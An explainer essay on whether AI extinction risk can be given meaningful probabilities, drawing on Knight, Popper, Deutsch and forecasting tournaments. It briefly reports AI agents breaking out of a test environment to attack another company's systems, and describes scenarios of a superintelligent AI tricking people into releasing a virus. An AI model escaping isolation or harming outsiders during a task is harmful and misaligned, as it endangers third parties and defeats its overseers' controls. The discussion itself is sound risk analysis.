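# Whether AI risks can be quantified, and how to act on known risks when they cannot

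## The question and the terms it needs

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's estimate of how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. AI researchers had traded such figures among themselves for years before one reached the general news in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (work on making AI systems act as people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on the social network X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Some people start from a number like this when deciding what governments and companies should do. Others hold that nobody can justify such a number, because nobody can forecast the long-run future, and that risk management should address harms whose causes people can already describe.

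Both camps use the words "risk", "probability" and "quantification" in more than one sense, and a good part of the quarrel comes from that.

### The posts of September 2026

Several reports garbled Hubinger's statement, which was a reply to a post by Jacob Coxon. On Tuesday 8 September, Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. In the post, which CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes at length, he explained that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but he gave no probability. Hubinger replied that evening, US time, that Coxon was right, and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". *Anthropic insiders warn AI could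 kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes and links to both posts.

Later reports varied in whom they credited for the figure and what timeframe they gave. The Canadian newspaper L'Express credited it to Coxon. The Irish Times credited an unnamed "whistleblower" at Anthropic and moved the date to 2030. L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gave the timeframe as "this decade" in the summary and "within the next decade" in the text.

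The wrong date is more misleading than the wrong name. If the danger were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would be about 1% a year, while a 10% chance by the end of 2030 would be nearly 2.5% a year. Hubinger does not think the danger is constant, though. In a follow-up reproduced in Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'* (2026), he called the risk from present models low and said he worried about superintelligence (AI far more capable than the ablest people) arising from systems that improve themselves. Retellings also tend to drop the sign in front of his figure. "More than 10%" is a minimum, so someone whose real estimate was 60% could have written the same sentence.

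The term p(doom) dates from 2009 and at first had little to do with AI. Tim Tyler, a programmer, used it in a comment on the web forum LessWrong to mean the probability that the world would end from any cause. He wondered why people had so consistently overestimated it, and suspected the reason was that alarm attracts attention. AI researchers later adopted the term, and it spread more widely in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4.

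P(doom) has never had a fixed meaning. Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, lists some of the things it can stand for: the chance that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, the same chance over 80 to 200 years, or the chance that everyone dies *if* someone builds a superintelligence. Suppose a researcher gives a 40% chance to superintelligence arriving within the decade and a 30% chance to its killing everyone if it does arrive. Her p(doom) is 30% if the term is conditional on that arrival, and 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% if it is unconditional, counting only that route. Two people who give 30% and 12% may therefore agree on both underlying probabilities.

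The meaning of "doom" varies just as much. In their textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but leaves recovery possible. They reserve "existential" for losses from which humanity could never recover its potential, including extinction, permanent rule by machines, and a dictatorship that can never be removed. Hubinger spoke only of extinction, so his figure doesn't cover the other existential outcomes.

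### Frequency, credence and Knight's distinction

A probability can be a frequency, meaning how often something happens. In this sense, "the chance of a six is one in six" means that about a sixth of a long run of die throws come up six. Hubinger's figure has to be a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim. It cannot be a frequency because humanity has never gone extinct and can do so only once, a point that the explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* also makes.

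The textbook definition of a credence uses bets. Someone has a credence of 10% in rain tomorrow if she thinks 10 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. The LessWrong note *how to define p doom and why it matters* points out that this definition fails for an apocalypse. A ticket that pays out when everyone is dead is worth nothing, however likely its holder thinks that is. A comparison without money avoids this problem. Someone has a credence of 10% in extinction if she is exactly as confident of it as of drawing the one red ball from an urn of ten. This gives the number a meaning, but whether it has any basis is a separate question, for which the standard vocabulary comes from economics.

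Frank Knight, an American economist, distinguished risk from uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). In his technical sense, a person faces risk when she knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and uncertainty when she has no valid basis for the probabilities. (In ordinary speech, and in phrases like "existential risk", "risk" just means a possible harm.) Knight used the distinction to explain profit. A business can insure against a measurable risk and count the premium as a cost, so he reasoned that profit must be the reward for bearing uncertainty that nobody can measure. Three examples show how knowledge of the outcomes or their probabilities can be missing.

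The first example is the throw of a fair die. We know all six possible outcomes, and because the cube is symmetrical, we also know before any throw that each has a probability of one in six. An informed person's credence will match the long-run frequency.

A driver's chance of an accident in the coming year is a little harder to estimate. An insurer can list the possible outcomes, but drivers have no symmetry to reason from, so the insurer looks at the accident records of similar drivers. Statisticians call such a set of past cases a reference class. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use this example in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay that they reposted in October 2026. The class might be all drivers in the same city, and the insurer can narrow it by age or type of car. The data are still incomplete, because no record covers this driver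 on next year's roads, and different records give different estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest a spread of perhaps 20%, so that one data set might yield 5 accidents a year per hundred drivers and another 6. An insurer with thousands of customers can tolerate that spread because it needs an accurate estimate only for the whole pool.

The last example is loss of control over a future AI system. There are no past cases, and the analogies that forecasters have tried, such as the extinction of animal species or the industrial revolution, are remote from it. There is also no tested theory from which to derive the probability, as there is for a throw of the die, where the probability follows from the die's shape. If everyone at least agreed on what could happen, this would be Knightian uncertainty, in which the possible outcomes can be listed but not given well-founded probabilities.

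But even the list is in doubt, and so is the account of how one event would lead to another. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (2026) reports several people's views on the mechanism. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thought that a much smarter system could trick a human into making and releasing a deadly virus. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, suggested that the system might use an automated laboratory and not need to trick anyone. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, replied that the whole process collapses if one piece is out of place, and that designing drugs would otherwise be easy. They had different models of the world, so they disagreed about more than the value of an agreed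 quantity. Deep uncertainty is the usual name for situations in which the parties do not know or cannot agree on the outcomes, the model or the probabilities.

The boundaries between these cases are gradual, as Narayanan and Kapoor concede about reference classes. Knight's distinction is separate from the one between frequency and credence, because people can have a credence about something that is uncertain in Knight's sense. Hubinger may be sincere in his "more than 10%" and may have thought about it harder than almost anyone. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern neural networks, called 10% "not unreasonable" in a recent interview and added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. The economist Tim Harford quotes the interview in his *Financial Times* column of 23 September 2026. Hinton's two statements are consistent, because he can have a credence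 while thinking that nobody has a method for producing an estimate.

### Expected value and how much of it needs numbers

The basis matters because of what people do with the number. The usual rule for turning probabilities into decisions is expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. In symbols,

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ,

where the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose that a company can buy a safeguard for $2 million which is certain to prevent an accident costing $100 million. If the accident has a probability of 10%, going without the safeguard has an expected cost of 0.10 × $100 million + 0.90 × $0 = $10 million, and the company should buy. If the probability is 1%, the expected cost is $1 million and the safeguard is a bad purchase. The answer changes at 2%. A manager who cannot tell whether the true figure lies above or below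 that point gets no instruction from the sum.

The full calculation needs a complete list of the possible outcomes, each with a probability and a loss. This may be called exhaustive quantification. It is possible for a bet on a die. Car insurance comes close, partly because the policy caps what the insurer can lose. Nobody has such a list for AI, and hardly anyone who quotes a p(doom) claims to. Hubinger's post gives a lower bound on the probability of one outcome over one period, with no figures for the others.

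That is partial quantification. An analyst may give a range instead of a single number, estimate one step in a chain of events and leave the rest open, or count incidents. Grey and Segerie cite a public database of more than 1,000 incidents in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. The count shows which kinds of failure recur, but it does not give a probability of harm because nobody knows how many uses of AI to divide it by.

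An identified risk is a harm whose causal pathway people can describe from present evidence, whether or not they know its probability. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI was testing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) in a supposedly isolated environment when the agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The incident revealed a pathway in which developers give an agent a task, the isolation fails, and the agent attacks an outside system while working on the task. An engineer can strengthen the isolation without knowing whether such a break-in would happen once in a hundred tests or once in a hundred thousand.

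An identified risk can be large, and its full harm need not have happened yet. Risks can also be more or less identified. In Larsen's virus story, the first step has some support because scientists already consult AI systems about laboratory work. The later steps, in which the system forms a plan to kill and a human unwittingly carries it out, are conjecture. Much of the practical disagreement is about how many steps can be conjectural before a pathway no longer counts as identified.

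### Three separate claims

With these terms it is possible to state three claims that participants in the dispute often run together:

- **A.** Nobody can forecast the long-run future.
- **B.** No probability of AI catastrophe has a justification good enough for public policy.
- **C.** Risk management should act on identified risks and not wait for exhaustive quantification.

A is about human knowledge in general, B is about one family of estimates and one use of them, and C is about conduct. A person can accept any one of them and reject the other two.

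Narayanan and Kapoor hold B without A. They object to governments using probabilities of extinction from AI as a guide, but they think quantitative forecasting is good in general, and Narayanan advises a panel that collects experts' forecasts about AI. They also accept that scientists can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact, because the system is purely physical. It is also possible to hold B without C, since an official might agree that the probabilities are worthless and conclude that no rule should pass until there are better estimates.

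Holding A without B is less common but coherent. An analyst might regard any statement about the year 2100 as guesswork and still trust an estimate of the chance that an AI-assisted attack causes a catastrophe over the next two years, if it were based on tests of existing systems. If she also wanted every rule to wait for a full analysis of costs and benefits, she would reject C as well.

C appeals even to people who accept neither of the other claims. Someone who trusts long-range forecasts and accepts Hubinger's figure still has good reason to repair known faults in the isolation of AI agents now. C does not limit risk management to identified risks. The stronger view that it should be limited to them would rule out spending on dangers that nobody can yet trace step by step, and it needs its own argument. B does not provide one, because showing that a 10% estimate is unjustified does not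 show that the true chance is small.

Few public statements fit only one letter. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher and the author of a book on prediction, wrote on her Substack that "the future doesn't get predicted – it gets produced", which sounds like A. But The Irish Times reports that in her book she judges the lower estimates of AI catastrophe, which come from people with good forecasting records, to be probably closer to the truth. That judgement makes sense only if some forecasts running to the end of the century are better than others. Harford comes nearer to C when he says there are serious conversations to be had about foreseeable harms, such as lost jobs and misinformation. But he includes preventing extinction among those conversations, and asks whether swapping p(doom) figures is a way to start them or to avoid them.

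The claims give each other some support. If A is true, then B is true of any estimate about a time far enough ahead. How far that is, and whether the ten years in Hubinger's post are far enough, depends on why the future would be unpredictable.

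## Whether the growth of knowledge can be predicted

The best-known argument that nobody can forecast the long-run future comes from Karl Popper (1902–1994), an Austrian-born philosopher of science. He was arguing against what he called historicism, the belief that history follows laws that social scientists can discover and use to predict the future. His main modern example was Marx's forecast that capitalism must collapse and give way to communism. Critics have since used the argument against people who assign probabilities to human extinction.

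### Popper's five steps

By 1935 Popper had worked out most of his case against historicism, but on his own account he had shown only that it was a poor method. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he claimed to have refuted it "for strictly logical reasons". Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post about the preface, quotes his outline, which in substance runs:

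1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no scientific theory of historical development from which to predict history.
5. So historicists have misconceived their basic aim, and historicism collapses.

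As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, knowledge here includes new social theories and religious ideas as well as science, because these also change what people do.

The argument depends almost entirely on step 2, the claim that the growth of knowledge is unpredictable. Popper found this claim convincing in itself, writing that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Suppose that someone in 1957 had predicted the internet in full, including how it would work and why. She would have had that knowledge in 1957, and later engineers would have had nothing left to discover. A complete prediction of a future discovery therefore contradicts itself, because anyone who made it would already have made the discovery. A lucky guess avoids this contradiction, but Popper was asking about rational methods, which require reasons as well as a correct description.

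He conceded that these remarks are not a proof. He published a fuller proof in *The Open Universe* (1982), and summarised it as showing that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict "its own future results". Roughly, a computer that will finish a calculation on Friday cannot give the answer on Monday, because it will not have finished by then. A faster computer might finish sooner, but a society has no faster computer outside it, because all its predictors are part of what they would have to predict.

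Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that step 2 is true only by definition. Popper uses "future knowledge" to mean whatever people will know later but do not know now, so it follows trivially that nobody knows any of it now. A teacher could likewise say that her pupils will fail to answer the questions they cannot answer, but this would not show that the exam contains any such questions.

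The objection succeeds against Popper's claim to have used logic alone. It does little harm to the premise, because there is historical evidence for it even though it doesn't follow from the definition. People have repeatedly learned things that nobody had anticipated, and the writer for Mises Wire would bet that this will continue. Step 2 is therefore a well-supported generalisation, not a theorem. It is also a forecast that surprising discoveries will keep coming, so anyone who accepts it accepts that some things about the growth of knowledge are predictable.

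### Deutsch on prophecy, and Masrani on longtermism

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and one of the founders of quantum computing, built on Popper in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He separates prediction, which draws conclusions from good explanations, from prophecy, which claims to know what nobody can know yet. He calls an explanation good if it is hard to vary while still accounting for the facts. In *Against Bayesianism*, an interview with the podcaster Joe Walker, he praised an argument from Jules Verne's *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Seas*, written when nobody knew whether the Antarctic was land or frozen sea. Without using probabilities or any past record of polar continents, Verne reasoned that icebergs come from glaciers, glaciers form on land, and the far south has more icebergs than the far north, so there must be a continent at the South Pole.

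Deutsch's example is that nobody in 1900 could have predicted the future of energy production, because scientists had only just discovered radioactivity and did not know that it could yield useful energy. He then imagines someone in 1900 who learns by magic that nuclear power is coming. She might have concluded that people would burn much less coal and oil after 1950 and that the climate would not warm. She would have been wrong, because she could not have known that an environmental movement would turn people against nuclear energy. Knowing about one discovery doesn't help much if the outcome also depends on later ideas.

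Deutsch goes well beyond Popper's five steps by claiming that no good explanation can predict even "the probability of an outcome" where new knowledge will significantly affect the course of events (quoted in Zender, *The Unknowable Future*). This claim bears on p(doom). Walker asked him about the philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. Deutsch replied that people should not use such figures to set priorities. He made an exception for asteroids from the asteroid belt, since astronomers can calculate how often those will hit the Earth, but not for objects from the far edge of the solar system or beyond, because he thinks nobody can estimate the odds for those.

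This claim rests on Deutsch's view that probabilities belong to physical processes, such as the shuffling of cards. He calls it a "terrible mistake" to treat them as measures of how people think about the cards, so on his view a credence isn't a probability. Someone who accepts credences needs another reason to agree that they are worthless wherever new knowledge matters.

In *against longtermism* (2020), Vaden Masrani applied these ideas to a draft paper by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. They had defended strong longtermism, the view that the best choices today are those with the best effects on the very distant future, so that a first assessment can often ignore the next hundred or even thousand years. Their case relied on expected values, which require probabilities for events such as a catastrophe caused by AI. Masrani replied that anyone who assigns such probabilities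 is claiming knowledge nobody has. He wrote that a person in the year 1200 could not have given even a low credence to the invention of the internet in the 1990s, because she could not have thought of it.

He also argued that the probabilities have no mathematical meaning, because there are infinitely many possible futures. He imagined an endless row of alternating white and black balls, in which the black balls represent futures where a catastrophe has destroyed humanity. Half the balls appear to be black. But if the same balls are rearranged so that two black ones follow each white one, two thirds appear to be black, even though none have been added or removed.

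This proves less than he wanted, because infinitely many possibilities can have definite probabilities. If the first future on the list has a probability of 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8 and so on, the total is 1, whatever order the futures are in. A forecaster can also sort all futures into two groups, those with people alive in 2100 and those without, and assign only two probabilities. In either case, she needs data or a tested theory to choose the probabilities, because mathematics alone doesn't determine them.

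Masrani also makes this complaint, and it is his better one. Greaves and MacAskill compared a malaria charity, whose cost per life saved comes from careful measurement, with efforts to prevent a world dictatorship or an AI catastrophe, whose chances of success they had assumed for illustration. He objected that the calculations look alike even though only the first rests on knowledge. This objection supports B, the claim that no probability of AI catastrophe is justified well enough for policy, but not A, the claim that nobody can forecast the long-run future. A person could agree with Masrani that the data are missing and still think that somebody may one day collect them.

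### Predicting that a discovery will come

The contradiction in step 2 arises only when someone predicts the content of a discovery. A doctor can give a 30% chance of a cure for Alzheimer's disease by 2040 without knowing what the cure will be. Similarly, people at the start of the twentieth century expected television and could describe what it would do before they knew how to build a set.

It is hard to avoid having credences about future discoveries. If a bookmaker offered odds of 100 to 1 on a commercial fusion power plant running by 2030, and the same odds on there being none, someone with no view on the matter would not care which bet she took. Almost everybody would prefer one of them, which shows that people have credences about inventions, though not that the credences are any good. Even an expert can misjudge how close a discovery is. On the morning of 19 September 1994 the mathematician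 Andrew Wiles, who understood the state of his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem better than anyone, was close to giving it up, but he found the missing idea that same morning. We need the forecasting records, rather than one such case, to judge whether experts' credences are useful on the whole.

Masrani's observer in 1200 is in a worse position than any of these people because she lacks the concepts to describe the event. Someone who asks today whether AI will cause human extinction can say what would count as the event and can examine existing AI systems, but they may be unable to conceive of some of the routes to extinction and some of the defences against it. They can add "something nobody has thought of" to their list and assign it a probability, but they have no model from which to derive that number.

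Popper left room for conditional forecasts. He wrote that his argument rules out predicting history only to the extent that the growth of knowledge influences it, and that economists can still test theories by predicting what will happen under stated conditions. Naimisha Forest likens this to the work of Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of how societies change, checks them against historical data, and reserves the word "prophecy" for unconditional statements about what will happen. A p(doom) that applies only if someone builds a superintelligence is conditional in form, but it would not have impressed Popper, because the forecasts he had in mind come from theories that people can test, and nobody has tested a theory of what superintelligent systems do.

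Deutsch's distinction between prediction and prophecy is less sharp than it appears. He told Walker that he admired a book from around 1970 which argued that the Soviet Union would not survive until 1984. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. Deutsch defended the book as an explanation of why the system could not last. But the country's fate depended on ideas that Soviet citizens and politicians had yet to form, so the book was prophecy on a strict reading of his rule. If it was a legitimate prediction, then a good explanation can sometimes support predictions over years in which people learn and invent a great deal.

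### Eclipses, populations, transistors, food and the atom

The argument barely weakens forecasts of eclipses. Astronomers can date an eclipse centuries ahead because nobody can yet move the Moon. Deutsch points out that even a forecast of Mars's orbit assumes that people will not both learn how to move the planet and decide to do it. That assumption is safe for a long time, because moving a planet would take vastly greater powers than people have now.

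Population is partly predictable. Everyone who will be 30 in 2050 is already alive, so a demographer can estimate their number from present ages and death rates, and only a disaster or a very large medical advance would make her estimate badly wrong. To estimate the population of 2150, she has to guess how many children people not yet born will want, and what medicine will do for them. She uses the same method for both dates, but the estimate for 2150 depends far more on what people have yet to learn.

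A steady technical trend such as Moore's law looks like a counterexample to step 2. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had about 2,300. Forty years at that rate is 20 doublings, a factor of 2²⁰ or roughly a million, which gives about 2.4 billion for 2011. The largest processors that year had between two and three billion. The total was predictable even though engineers needed a long series of inventions to reach it, most of which nobody in 1971 could have described.

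Popper would have answered that a trend is not a law. He held that there are no laws of historical development, because history is a single process and nobody can test a law on one case. In a passage reproduced on the website Farnam Street, he remarks that the most careful study of one caterpillar will not help anyone predict that it will turn into a butterfly. A trend continues only while its causes do, and someone observing a single trend may not know those causes. Moore's law was also a forecast only of a quantity, so someone who trusted it in 1971 would have been right about the number of transistors but could not have derived from it what people would do with them.

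The English economist Thomas Malthus also relied on trends. *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) argued that an unchecked population doubles every 25 years, while the food supply grows at best by a fixed amount in that time. If both start at 1, after 225 years an unchecked population would have doubled nine times and reached 2⁹ = 512, while food would have reached at most 1 + 9 = 10. Malthus expected hunger, disease and restraint to hold the population down to what the land could feed, and to keep the poor near bare subsistence.

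By the end of those 225 years, in 2023, the world's population had grown about eightfold, and people on average ate better than in Malthus's day. Chemists had learned to make fertiliser from the nitrogen in the air, plant breeders had produced better crops, and families in most countries had begun to have fewer children. Malthus's arithmetic was correct, but he assumed a fixed increase in food, which was really a forecast of how much farmers and scientists would learn. Deutsch uses the term "Malthusian prophetic fallacy" for calculating what each additional person will consume while ignoring what that person may discover, which nobody can calculate.

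The history of atomic energy shows how soon new knowledge can overturn an expert's prediction. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine. His reason was that, with the methods of the day, physicists used far more energy to bombard atoms than they got back. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in the newspaper and soon afterwards thought of a better method. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, one neutron would lead to two, two to four and four to eight, and the reaction would sustain itself. Szilard did not know which element would do this. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium in Berlin in December 1938, and the first reactor ran in Chicago four years later.

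Rutherford knew as much about the nucleus as anyone alive, and his forecast lost its basis within weeks. Szilard's reasoning held up because it was conditional. He could say what was missing, an element with a certain property, and what would follow if somebody found it. Before anyone had found the element, he took the danger seriously enough to assign his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

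So how predictable an outcome is depends less on how many years away it is than on how much of it turns on things people have yet to learn. Whether a future AI system kills people depends on discoveries about how to build and control such systems. Popper's argument therefore applies to Hubinger's "more than 10%" within a decade more strongly than the short period would suggest, even beside the thousand years Masrani was discussing. It applies less strongly to conditional forecasts like Szilard's, in which someone works out from existing systems what would happen if those systems gained one particular ability.

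### Knowledge that might arrive too late

Unforeseen discoveries saved later generations from the hunger Malthus predicted, and the discovery that proved Rutherford wrong about atomic energy led to both nuclear power and nuclear weapons. If nobody can foresee future knowledge, nobody can foresee the new dangers and remedies it will bring.

Deutsch thinks that prophecy is nevertheless biased towards pessimism. In a review of his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist Michael Berry (2011) retells one of Deutsch's examples. When colour television became popular in the 1970s, a friend of Deutsch's worried that the red in the picture depended on europium, a rare element. He expected society to split into people who could afford a set and people who could not. Engineers later developed other kinds of colour display, such as liquid crystals. The friend knew about the shortage but could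 not foresee a solution that nobody had invented yet.

But with present knowledge, people can fail to foresee problems as easily as solutions. Nobody in 1900 could have listed nuclear war as a danger. And if forecasters knew that their estimates were biased towards pessimism, and by how much, they could lower them to remove the known bias.

Deutsch gives a more substantial reply in *The Principle of Optimism*, a chapter of his book, where he argues that all evils come from insufficient knowledge. People can achieve anything the laws of physics permit if they know how, so they can solve every particular evil, though he does not promise that they will. He tells of a prisoner who escapes execution by agreeing to teach the king's horse to talk within a year. In that year the king may die, or the prisoner may find a way out that he cannot yet imagine, and he would be foolish to plan as if no such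 idea could ever come.

In the interview Deutsch used the same principle against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls are white, representing beneficial technologies, but Bostrom argues that sooner or later somebody will draw a black one, a technology that destroys civilisation, unless governments impose extraordinary controls. Deutsch answered that every white ball reduces the number of black ones in the urn, because people who understand more can protect themselves against more. He added that many past civilisations fell because they lacked a little knowledge about hygiene or irrigation, and that none fell from having too much science.

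His point about the urn is good, since vaccines have made some once-deadly diseases harmless. The historical record gives him less support. It is short, because people have had weapons that could end a global civilisation within days only since the middle of the twentieth century. Every generation, including the last, would also see a record of survival, because nobody would be left to record the catastrophe that ended it.

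Deutsch acknowledges a limit to his principle when he writes that people fail because they "did not know enough, in time". He also claims that every disease is curable except brain damage that has destroyed the knowledge that made up the patient's personality. Doctors cannot restore that knowledge if it no longer exists anywhere. Human extinction would be the same kind of loss, since it would kill everyone who could have found a remedy. People usually learn from a mistake after it happens, as engineers do when they study the wreckage of a crashed aircraft. If nobody would survive a mistake, people need the knowledge to prevent it beforehand, and by Popper's step 2 nobody can guarantee that they will have it.

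Deutsch does not recommend waiting for knowledge to grow. He rejects both blind optimism, which he defines as proceeding as if one knew that bad outcomes will not happen, and the opposite policy of avoiding everything not known to be safe. He told Walker that too few people are working on defences against man-made pandemics. He also wants engineers to learn now how to build nuclear-powered spaceships, because an asteroid from an unexpected direction could arrive before they finished the first one.

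## How well long-range forecasts have done

Popper gave a reason to expect forecasts to fail where new knowledge matters, but he did not measure how often they fail. Measuring that requires collecting forecasts and later comparing them with what happened. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began doing this for political forecasts in the 1980s, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which he helped found, now does it for forecasts about AI.

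### How to grade a forecast

Many old predictions are hard to grade because they leave out necessary information. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* includes a 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion. The forecast gave no margin of error, so it is unclear whether a miss of 4% counts as a success.

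Tetlock's solution was to ask for the probability that a precisely defined event would happen by a fixed date. A grader can then apply a scoring rule, a formula that compares probabilities with outcomes. The best known is the Brier score,

(f − x)²,

where f is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Suppose Ann gives a 90% chance that a ceasefire will last the year, and Ben gives 60%. If it lasts, Ann scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and Ben scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If it fails, Ann scores 0.9² = 0.81 and Ben scores 0.6² = 0.36. Anyone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

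One result may be luck, so graders average over many. Suppose Ann gives each of ten ceasefires a 90% chance of lasting, and Ben gives each 60%. If nine last, Ann's average Brier score is 0.09 and Ben's is 0.18, where lower is better. If only six last, Ann averages 0.33 and Ben 0.24. In each case the better score goes to the person whose probability matched how often the ceasefires lasted. Forecasters call this match calibration, and it is only part of the skill. Someone who says 80% every time is perfectly calibrated if eight in ten ceasefires last, but the Brier score also rewards forecasters who can tell a strong ceasefire from a weak one.

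Researchers also use the logarithmic score, −ln(p), where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If an event happens, someone who gave it a 1% chance has a Brier score of 0.98, not much worse than the 0.81 of someone who gave it 10%. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 2.3, and the score of someone who gave it no chance is infinite.

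### Forecasts that took 25 years to come due

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock graded specialists' forecasts about politics and economics, mostly one to five years ahead. The specialists struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields. On changes of leader, changes of policy and the state of the economy, they had trouble beating the assumption that the past rate of change would continue. Their accuracy fell the further ahead they looked. Readers often concluded that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, but Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that the book did not show this.

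The book had no evidence about forecasts beyond five years. But Tetlock had asked two small groups, 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, for longer-range forecasts, and by 2022 he could grade their 25-year forecasts. Both groups estimated the chance that each country on a list would declare itself a nuclear power and back the claim with a test explosion. The 1997 group also estimated the chances of secessions and border changes. Tetlock chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gave the forecasters a fair chance. But the forecasters worked under poor conditions, spending about a minute on each country and answering only in steps of ten percentage points.

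The table shows average Brier scores, where lower is better. The "true rate" columns show what a forecaster would have scored by using the actual frequency of change over the period as the probability for every case. Nobody could have known that frequency in advance.

| Years ahead | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: true rate | Borders: specialists | Borders: others | Borders: true rate |
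|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The specialists in nuclear proliferation still did well at 25 years. On average they had given a 72% chance to the cases that came true and 9% to those that did not, while the other forecasters had given 52% and 13%. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), a follow-up analysis, found that an official who wanted to act once the probability passed some threshold would have done better with the specialists' forecasts, whatever threshold she chose. On borders, specialists had no advantage, and errors grew two and a half times as fast with each added year as they did on proliferation.

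A likely reason for the difference is that a bomb programme takes many years and leaves traces, so specialists could already know much of what mattered. But many border changes depended on wars and political movements that had not yet begun. We would expect this pattern from Popper's argument.

The nuclear result rests on very few events, however. Of the 42 questions about the next 25 years, only five asked about something that then happened, and those five involved just three countries. India accounted for one, and Pakistan and North Korea for two each because both groups had answered questions about them. Tetlock and his colleagues also concede that they asked easy questions in "a placid period of history". Their study refutes the claim that forecasting 25 years ahead is always impossible, but it doesn't establish how often it is possible.

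The forecasters also had trouble adding up risk over time. If the chance of a nuclear war were 1% every year, the chance of at least one in a century would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Most of those who gave an event at least a 10% chance within five years gave it lower chances within 10 and 25 years than a constant yearly risk would imply.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament applied the method to questions about human extinction. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants: 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers, and 80 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record on short-range questions. Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency, or by doing very well on a public forecasting website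 (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The participants spent months writing out their reasons, reading one another's and trying to change one another's minds, and those who succeeded in persuading others earned money.

Nobody could reward accurate forecasts of human extinction after the event, so the Institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will answer. In theory, if everyone expects the others to work hard and get close to the truth, the best way to match them is to look for the truth too. Researchers had earlier used the method to forecast the effects of Covid-19 policies, and the forecasts were as good as those from ordinary scoring. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it works for extinction. Hard work may not bring anyone closer to the truth if there is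 little evidence to find, and now that the Institute has published its medians, later forecasters can match one another by repeating them.

The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Forecasters also disagreed widely within each group. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter gave 0.25% or less. A quarter of the superforecasters gave 1% or more, while the lowest quarter gave figures too close to zero to read off the published graph.

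Four months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active. In the comments below the announcement, one participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting his own reasoning in the meantime. Another suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. Poor discussion may explain part of the continued disagreement, but Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation, that nobody had evidence strong enough to persuade anyone else, is at least as plausible.

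The mix of participants may also have skewed the results. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and existential risk is a central concern of that movement. Half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually willing to take extinction seriously.

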